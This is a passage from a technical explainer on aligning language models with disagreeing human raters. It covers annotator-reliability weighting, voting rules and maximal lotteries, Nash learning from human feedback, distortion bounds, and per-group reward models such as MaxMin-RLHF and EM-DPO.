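where λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous pair, 0.62 for the example and 0.5 for an even split. No choice of λ can push a pair's weight below 0.5, so the labels and the discarded ties probably matter more than the weights do.

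An experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and MultiPref supports this. The measure was how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, after correcting for length. The rate was 35.6% with ordinary DPO and 38.3% with RGPO. Removing RGPO's loss weights lowered its rate to 37.5%, and removing its reliability estimates lowered it to 35.8%.

RGPO also improved the length-corrected win rate with a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with two other training losses. Some gains were small, though, and a few scores on a second benchmark fell. On HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO slightly lowered Llama's score, from 30.3% before training to 28.8%, while RGPO raised it to 31.8%.

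Huang and colleagues tested their method on natural disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the same two datasets where Zhang and colleagues had traced most disputes to taste or unclear prompts. Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a "latent true preference", though they add that this is a statistical summary and not meant to force one objectively correct answer. Their method labelled 29% of pairs as ties on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with 12% on each under simple voting. They describe the extra ties as ambiguous, noisy samples, but many may be pairs on which people want different things.

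The same caution applies to the reliability scores. They averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, and the lowest ones mostly belonged to annotators who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who came first in a pair's list of ratings as one person, everyone who came second as another, and so on. The method still helped, but its scores there can't measure any individual's reliability.

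A higher win rate also doesn't show that the outvoted annotators were wrong. Another language model decides which response wins, and such judges tend to pick a winner even where people are divided.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

If a rater is known to be always wrong, their answers are as informative as those of a rater who is always right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training simulated robots on comparisons between pieces of behaviour. The method uses the version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the score gap by α, but allows α to be negative.

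Training starts with every score at zero and every rater equally trusted. The first updates are therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the scores move in the direction that most raters favour. As gaps open up between the scores, each rater's trust begins to move as well. For a single comparison with score gap Δ, the slope of the loss with respect to α is

$$\big(\sigma(\alpha\Delta) - y\big)\,\Delta$$

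where y is 1 if the rater picked the first item and 0 if not. Suppose the first item leads by 2 and the rater's α is 0. A vote for the first item gives a slope of −1, so training raises α. A vote for the second gives +1, so training lowers it. For someone who votes at random, the two cancel out on average and α stays near zero. For someone who keeps voting against the scores, α turns negative, and each vote for the second item then counts in favour of the first.

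The method also rescales the trust values so that the largest in magnitude is always 1 or −1. It then further reduces the influence on the scores of raters with values near zero, while raters with strongly negative values keep their influence.

Reversing every score and every trust value would fit the votes equally well, the same ambiguity as in the three-rater example. The majority of raters determines which direction the method chooses. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversary who systematically preferred the worse item, the method always recovered the right direction, but it never did with one reliable rater and three adversaries.

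TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time in a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with one adversary among four simulated raters. The best competing method succeeded about half as often, and one that treated all raters as equally reliable stayed near zero. In a walking task with few comparisons, replacing a random rater with an adversary usually improved TriTrust-PBRL's result, because it could reverse the adversary's votes but learn nothing from random ones.

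All the raters in these tests were simulated, and the true reward was known, so votes conflicted only because of random error or systematic opposition to that reward. A person with the opposite taste would vote exactly like an adversary. In the town, the method would learn to treat each request for a long answer as support for a short one. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people legitimately hold different values, reversing a dissenter's votes could override valid preferences.

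### What data could tell them apart

Asking raters the same question twice can separate carelessness from taste. Suppose raters split 73 to 27 on a pair. If they all have the same taste and the minority votes are careless mistakes, a rater who sees the pair again will give the same answer 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. If the split reflects two settled tastes, raters will repeat their answers close to 100% of the time.

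Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other questions before each repeat. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would raise the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. Rewording some questions would also identify annotators whose answers depend on the phrasing.

If developers record who gave each judgement, they can check whether the same people keep ending up in the minority. A rater who really prefers long answers will choose them again on other questions, whereas a careless rater's vote for a long answer doesn't predict their next vote. Developers could then group raters by taste instead of treating the smaller group as less reliable. This only works if each person judges many pairs. MultiPref's 227 annotators averaged about 184 judgements each, but some gave very few.

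Neither kind of data reveals a consistent mistake. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reject the correct answer every time, and so will everyone who shares the belief, so the error looks like a minority taste. If annotators state a reason, such as "it names the wrong capital", the developer can check it. Reasons also show when two people mean different things by "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they judge, asking for separate ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity, and letting people answer "unsure". Stated reasons need checking too, since someone who makes up an opinion on the spot can probably make up a reason for it.

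## Choosing one policy by a voting rule

Once developers have dealt with careless and mistaken votes, some of the remaining disagreement will be real differences in taste. If they still want one policy for everyone, they need a rule for turning the votes into a choice. Elections need the same kind of rule. Here, the responses are the candidates, the raters are the voters, and each comparison is a vote between two candidates. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, dates back to the eighteenth century.

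RLHF already follows one of these rules, Borda count, which is why it can fail to choose a response that 60% of people prefer to every alternative. One fix is to choose the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other by majority vote, but such a response doesn't always exist.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses like this:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
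|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. For example, two thirds of people might prefer response A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Whichever response the policy gives, there is another that two thirds of people prefer.

No reward model can represent this cycle of preferences, because scores can't form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. In a finite sample, one of them will score slightly higher by chance, and a policy trained with a weak enough KL penalty will then give that response nearly every time.

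If three people rank three responses at random, they produce a cycle one time in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that with only three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. But real people don't rank responses at random, and a cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if some other response beats them all.

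There seems to be no published count of how often cycles occur in real preference data. To detect a cycle, developers would need several votes on each of the three pairs among the same three responses, but many datasets contain only one pair per prompt.

### Maximal lotteries

One way out of the cycle is for the policy to choose at random. The margin M(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. In a game based on this margin, two players secretly pick responses a and b, and the first player wins M(a, b) from the second. A player who always picks A loses 1/3 to an opponent who picks C. A player who picks each response a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent.

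A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that at least breaks even against every other lottery q:

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b)\;\ge\;0 \quad\text{for every } q$$

Such a lottery always exists, because both players have the same options and neither can have an advantage. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and notes that linear programming can compute the lottery efficiently.

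If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it every time rather than choosing responses in proportion to their support. In the town where 73% of people want short answers, the lottery always gives short answers.

In a cycle of three responses, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the three groups make up 40%, 20% and 40% of people. A then beats B by 80% to 20%, while B beats C and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The lottery therefore gives A and B 20% each and C 60%. Borda count puts A first because A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, even though most people prefer C to A.

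The lottery also changes gradually as opinions shift. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33%, A has the highest Borda count, and if they make up 32%, 34% and 34%, C does. A policy that only maximizes the fitted score would switch completely from A to C, while no probability in the lottery would change by more than four percentage points. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument with a similar example. A KL penalty would soften the switch, but only by pulling the policy towards the old model, regardless of what people prefer.

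Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). They simulated people with favourite colours, drew 2,048 comparisons among red, blue and green, and trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a method that approximates a maximal lottery.

When 60% of the simulated people liked blue best, RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red, which had the highest Borda count. Removing green from the options made RLHF give blue instead. The lottery method gave blue with or without green. With cyclic preferences, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green. The experiment confirms the theory, but because its prompt had only three one-word answers, it doesn't show how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

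### From dueling rankers to Nash learning

Researchers had already faced this problem with search engines. In the dueling bandits problem, a search engine has many candidate rankers. For each query, it picks two, interleaves their results and learns only which one won. It has to find good rankers without showing users too many bad results.

If the contests form a cycle, no single ranker is best, and a sensible target is a mixture of rankers that wins at least half its contests against any other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the equivalent among policies a "von Neumann winner", which is another name for a maximal lottery.

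Nash learning from human feedback looks for such a winner among language-model policies. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start with a language model that can already compare two responses and train it further on human comparisons.

A preference model can represent a cycle of preferences because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. With unlimited data, its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on how often developers sampled that pair, whereas a reward model's scores do depend on how often each pair was sampled.

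Write P(π beats π′) for the chance that a person prefers a response from policy π to one from π′. The method looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each player's objective includes a KL penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the starting model. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Munos and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one such equilibrium. Without the penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery.

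Linear programming is no use here, since there are far too many possible responses. Repeatedly training the policy to beat its latest version can go round in circles, from A to C to B and back to A. Training against a mixture of all past versions avoids this, but storing and running many copies of a language model is expensive. The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the starting model. Each round has three steps:

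1. Build an opponent by blending the current policy with the starting model.
2. Work out each response's chance of beating a response drawn from the opponent.
3. Start from the opponent's probabilities and raise those of the responses that beat it more often.

In symbols, with step size η,

$$\pi_{\text{opp}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{opp}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \text{ beats } \pi_{\text{opp}})\big)$$

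For example, in the cycle with three equal groups, the starting model might give each response a third of the time, and the current policy might give A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With η = 1 and τ = 0.5, the opponent gives A about 46% of the time and B and C 27% each. Against this opponent, A wins 50% of the time, B 47% and C 53%. The new policy gives A 46%, B 26% and C 28%, which is closer to equal shares. C gains more than B because C beats A.

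Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, not just to an average of all the policies so far.

Developers can't list every response a real language model could give, so they sample one from the policy and one from the opponent, and use the preference model's estimate, minus ½ and a KL term, as the reward. Munos and colleagues tried this on summarizing Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. Their best version beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, while a version trained against itself won 49% and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison of RLHF and Nash learning, because the two methods relied on different learned models. Results from a single judge also don't measure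 how well either method serves people who disagree.

The method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) needs no further training of the policy. It samples N responses from the policy, uses a preference model to compare them in pairs, and draws the answer from the equilibrium mixture. The number of comparisons grows with N², so the method is practical only for a modest number of responses.

### Which voting principles RLHF breaks

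Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by the principles, or axioms, it satisfies. Majority consistency requires the rule to rank a response first if more than half of voters do. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority votes between pairs of responses form a ranking without cycles, the rule returns that ranking. Borda count violates both in the 60/40 example. It does satisfy Pareto optimality, which requires the rule to rank one response above another if every voter does.

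Reward models with shared parameters can violate even this last principle. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they proved that fitting the weights with practically any convex loss violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency for some sets of voters. The theorem applies to the Bradley–Terry loss, and also to the loss in Joachims's ranking support vector machine once the term that keeps the weights small is removed.

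Weights that better fit many pairs that voters disagree on may reverse the order of a pair that everyone agrees on. In the proof's example, every voter ranks response c′ above response c, but the fitted scores put c first. Ge and colleagues show that pairwise majority consistency fails even if developers compare every pair equally often. The theorem assumes fixed features, so it is less clear how often a large network that also learns its features would make such mistakes.

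Adding a near-duplicate of one response can also change which response Borda count picks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists these "clone effects" among the method's known faults. Suppose the model in the three-way cycle phrases A in two ways, making four responses. C then wins 56% of its comparisons on average, each version of A wins 50%, and B wins 44%. The second version of A breaks the tie in favour of C because C beats both versions.

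In a maximal lottery, the two versions of A split A's one-third probability, and B and C keep one third each. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists this property among the lottery's guarantees. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang instead keep the reward model and give near-copies less weight.

RLHF satisfies more of these principles under certain conditions. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that usually only one person labels each pair of responses, so the recorded win rate for a pair is 0% or 100%. They prove that if one response beats all the others in such data, the reward model gives it the highest score. If several people label each pair, developers can get the same result by training on the majority vote.

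But this guarantee concerns the recorded labels, and one label per pair doesn't reliably show what a majority wants. In the 60/40 example, suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle. RLHF would follow the majority of the recorded labels and still choose B more often than A, the response most people rank first. A real reward model also learns from similar prompts, so it partly pools the single votes again.

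Another response is to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a suitable reweighting restores both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Dai and Fleisig argue that some voting axioms, including majority consistency, have no clear meaning for a preference model, because it doesn't choose a single winner. The axioms also don't account for how much is at stake for each voter, as in the Pell Grant example.

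### How much average utility a voting rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss that the axioms ignore. They assume that each person gives each response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

Here β sets how strongly differences in utility affect choices, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time, while someone who values x only 0.1 more than y picks x 62% of the time.

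A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the achievable average.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The average utility is 0.2 for a and 0.08 for any other response. Yet a wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the choice curve flattens as the utility gap grows. A gap of 1 raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to 99%, only four times the increase from a gap of 0.1.

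Since every comparison is effectively a coin toss, a method that sees one comparison per person can't tell which response is a. If there are many responses, it will rarely pick a and will deliver an average utility of about 0.08, when 0.2 was possible. By making the small utility even smaller, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

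which is about 2.5 for β = 5. If each person gives several comparisons, a clever method might notice that the same people keep choosing a. The bound still applies, though, to RLHF, Nash learning and any other rule that rarely picks a response that loses to every other.

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. The proof replaces the choice curve with straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

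$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\right), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

This holds because the curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4, and lies above the straight line from zero to its value at a gap of 1. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Taking the average over people and responses therefore gives

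$$0\;\le\;\tfrac14\,U_{\text{Nash}}-\ell\,U_{\text{best}}$$

so U_best is at most 1/(4ℓ) times U_Nash, which is the same 2.5. The guarantee holds for any starting model, any KL limit and any sampling of pairs, provided every pair has some chance of being compared. With limited data, however, rarely sampled pairs can make the estimates much less accurate.

### Why a KL limit can hurt RLHF more

If the policy is free to move as far as it likes, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at most the square of the Nash bound, or about 6.4 for β = 5. A KL limit can make things much worse. Suppose people value three responses as follows, again with β = 5:

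| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Response c is clearly the best, but suppose the starting model almost never gives it and the KL limit prevents training from making it common. That leaves a choice between a and b. Most people prefer a, which would win 71% of direct comparisons with b.

Now suppose developers sampled c 150 times as often as a or b when they collected comparisons. The reward model then learns about a and b almost entirely from their comparisons with c. Response a wins 3.2% of these. Response b wins 3.6% because a few people strongly prefer it, so b gets the higher score. RLHF then shifts the policy to b, although a has more than six times b's average utility. Nash learning compares a and b directly and chooses a.

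With β = 10 and more extreme numbers, the ratio in this example can reach 500, compared with the Nash bound of 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same distortion because it learns the same policy in their setting.

This example assumes that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If they don't, some responses may rarely be compared directly, and RLHF has to infer their order from a chain of other comparisons. Each comparison in the chain can hide some loss of utility, and these losses multiply as the chain gets longer. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit, even for a fixed β. They add that LM Arena's leaderboard uses the same kind of fit and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

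All these figures are worst cases, and the examples behind them rely on very lopsided data. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the starting model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Haghtalab, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with limits on the size of rewards and concludes that it does nearly as well as possible in that case. When the responses come from a different source, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch with the starting model is extreme.

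Measured losses can be far smaller than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee.

The researchers then compared the learned policy with the best fixed policy for each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so a policy that raised the overall average was worse than random choice for some groups. A version of Nash learning that could give different groups different coffees reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08.

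### Why the average, and what it takes to find it

Distortion measures performance by average utility, and Shirali and colleagues argue for this goal when one policy has to serve everyone. A person's comparisons reveal only the differences between their rewards for responses. Adding 5 to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices, so it shouldn't change which response the policy favours.

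Many familiar goals fail this test. Suppose one type of user values A at 3 and B at 1, while another values A at 0 and B at 1. If the goal is to make the worse-off type as well off as possible, B is better, since its lowest value is 1 and A's is 0. If we add 5 to both of the second type's values, A's lowest value becomes 3, B's stays at 1, and A is now better. Ranking the options by the product of the two types' values gives the same reversal. A has the higher average both before and after the change.

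Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards pass the test. Equal weights are the natural choice, but the researchers accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and call this a social question rather than a purely technical one. The proof also requires rewards to have a common scale. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by treating consistent choices as strong preferences.

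The policy also depends on the sizes of the scores. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that two reward functions can rank all responses the same way and still produce different policies after training with a KL penalty. Ranking responses correctly by average utility is therefore not always enough to get the right policy.

Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to recover even that order, but a little information about raters helps. Shirali and colleagues' simplest method only needs to know which pairs of judgements came from the same person. Suppose half of all users value response b 2 units more than response a and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of the first half and 50% of the second pick b, or 69% overall. An ordinary fit to that combined rate gives a gap of only 0.8.

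The error grows with the variation between people. If Δ is a person's reward gap and Δ̄ its average, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big]\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Ordinary DPO ignores the last term. To estimate it, the researchers train a model to predict how often the same person would pick b twice. In the example this is (0.88² + 0.5²)/2, or 51%, while two different people would both pick b 48% of the time. The difference is the variance of people's choice probabilities, which the method uses to estimate the variance of their reward gaps. With this correction, the fitted gap is about 1.01.

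In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate and becomes less accurate when people differ greatly. Shirali and colleagues also have an exact method, but it makes no use of pairs on which the types disagree. They therefore suggest a more practical method when raters' types are known: train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons before training a single policy.

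## Separate reward models for different groups of people

A single policy has to treat everyone alike, whatever voting rule it follows. Developers can instead learn several reward functions, one for each group with similar preferences, and then either combine them in a way that protects smaller groups or choose among them for each user.

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) works out how much there is to gain from choosing for each user. Let z be the chance that a particular user prefers response A to response B. A policy that doesn't know the user picks the response with more support overall, while one that does picks that user's likelier favourite. Their success rates are

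$$V_{\text{one}} = \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big), \qquad V_{\text{each}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z,\,1-z)\big]$$

In the town, z is 1 for the 73% who want short answers and 0 for the rest, so choosing for each user raises the success rate from 73% to 100%. If everyone has the same taste but votes carelessly, z is 0.73 for everyone, and choosing for each user leaves the success rate at 73%. Choosing for each user is never worse in this calculation, but it helps only when users differ in which answer they usually prefer, and the policy needs information about each user's preference.

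### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward function for each group but still train one policy for everyone. Developers choose the number of groups, and the method works out who belongs to which:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
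3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from its own raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.
5. Calculate the average reward each group gets from the current policy, and find the group with the lowest.
6. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 5.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of expectation–maximization, the procedure also used to estimate raters' reliability, but here the unknown is each rater's group. Suppose one reward model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of four choices a rater made and 0.2 to the fifth, while another gives 0.2 to each of the four and 0.8 to the fifth. The five choices together are 64 times as likely under the first model, so the algorithm assigns the rater to that model's group.

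Steps 5 and 6 aim for the policy

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r_u is the reward function of group u. This can lead to a different response than maximizing the average, as in this example:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the larger group (80%) | 10 | 6 |
| Reward for the smaller group (20%) | 2 | 5 |
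| Average | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 |

Without the KL penalty, a policy that maximizes the average gives A, and one that maximizes the minimum gives B. The second policy would still give B if the smaller group made up 1% of people, because the minimum doesn't depend on group sizes.

Adding the same amount to all of one group's rewards can also change which response has the highest minimum reward, but not which has the highest average, the measure that Shirali and colleagues defend. Comparisons can't reveal such a shift. One remedy is to measure each group's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of what its own best policy would give it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, minimize the largest regret. In the table, always giving A leaves the smaller group with a regret of 3, and always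 giving B leaves the larger group with a regret of 4. Giving A 57% of the time limits both groups' regret to about 1.7.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so this experiment did not test the method on groups that wanted opposite things.

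A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. The clustering correctly grouped all 60 raters, 30 from each group, after four rounds.

The researchers then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. Judged by the second group's preferences, the MaxMin policies won 56–60% of the comparisons, while policies trained on a single reward model with raters split ten to one won 45–46%. But the MaxMin raters were evenly split, so a fairer comparison is with policies trained on a single reward model with evenly split raters, which won 52–54%. Each test used only 50 prompts, too few to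 measure gaps of a few points reliably. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and that training several reward models is expensive.

### When choices reveal the groups

Step 2 needs enough choices from each rater to tell the groups apart. Suppose half of all users like long answers, the other half like short ones equally strongly, and each person makes one comparison. Every comparison between a longer and a shorter answer then splits evenly:

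$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\Delta) = \tfrac12$$

where Δ is the score gap for someone who likes long answers. The result would be the same if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use this case to prove that one comparison per person can't identify the mix of tastes in a population, however many people take part.

Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can solve the problem. Suppose people who like long answers score a long, a medium and a short response at 2, 0 and −2, and people who like short answers score them the other way round. With the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three options, they choose as follows:

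| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who like long answers | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| People who like short answers | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Half of each | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| People who don't care about length | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The divided population now looks different from the indifferent one because it rarely picks the medium response. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem from econometrics that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, given an unlimited number of people. The theorem holds if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough in those features, and people's tastes don't affect which responses they see.

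The other option is to ask each person for many comparisons. The number needed grows with the number of features in the reward function and can reach thousands for a language model.

Even when developers can recover the split between groups, it may not reflect lasting tastes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers people who would have answered "neither" but had to choose one of two options.

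Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. Their method, EM-DPO, uses DPO to train a copy of the language model for each group, without separate reward models. It estimates the probability that each user belongs to each group and weights their choices accordingly. The table shows how often the best copy for each personality ranked the responses correctly.

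| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved results for the two opposed personalities, but the results were still far below those from training with known groups, which also used more data. The third personality did slightly better with one model for everyone.

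Real raters may not fall into clear groups. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) clustered 21 workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each. These models picked the preferred response 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on data from all the workers.

### Matching the split without knowing who voted

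Many datasets don't record who cast each vote. For these, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) proposes learning a weighted set of reward functions without trying to find the real groups. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response should match the proportion of people who prefer it, a property the paper calls pairwise calibration.

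In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Two reward functions, one for each order, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce the split on every pair exactly. A single reward function can only put all its weight on one side of each pair. If it always matches the majority, its error is 0.4 on A versus B and on A versus C, and 0 on B versus C.

Formally, let p(x, y₁, y₂) be the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ for prompt x, and p̂ the total weight of the reward functions that score y₁ higher. A set is ε-calibrated if

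$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt and a known list of responses. But an approximately calibrated set can be small, however many people voted. If we draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 reward functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01. Developers can't observe people's reward functions, so this proves only that such a set exists.

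To build one, Halpern and colleagues train a reward model on the vote shares, then train another on the errors that remain, and so on, adjusting the weights each time. They did this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares better than an ideal single model that always picks the majority's choice. That baseline is weak, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split from its score gap, though it can't supply several policies with different preferences.

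A calibrated set of reward models can still misrepresent the people whose preferences it models. If half of them rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet B is the first choice of half the people in the second population and of nobody in the first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that only richer questions, such as asking people to pick the best of three responses, could distinguish the two populations.

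They suggest three ways to use the resulting policies: the system can show several answers or merge them into one, let the user choose a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. In the town, the random draw would keep the variety of answers but match the asker's taste only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with 73% for always giving short answers. Getting the full benefit of separate policies therefore still requires knowing who is asking.

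### Sharing data between people

A separate reward model for each person would need far more comparisons than most people give. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, reduce the number by having everyone share most of the model. Person i's reward for a response y is

$$r_i(y) = \theta_i\cdot\psi(y)$$

where ψ turns the response into a short list of features, and the weights θ_i set how much the person cares about each. All the comparisons help to learn ψ, and only θ_i is personal. Suppose the language model describes a response by 4,096 numbers, ψ reduces them linearly to 10 features, and there are 1,000 people. Separate models need about 4.1 million weights, while the shared version needs about 51,000. For a new user, developers keep ψ fixed and fit only the 10 personal weights.

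No one's weights can capture a taste that depends on something the shared features ψ leave out. Park and colleagues' proofs assume that the features cover everyone's tastes, and that people differ enough for the data to reveal all the features.

They also study clusters, with one reward function per cluster. Leaving out constants and a minor term, their bound on the error is

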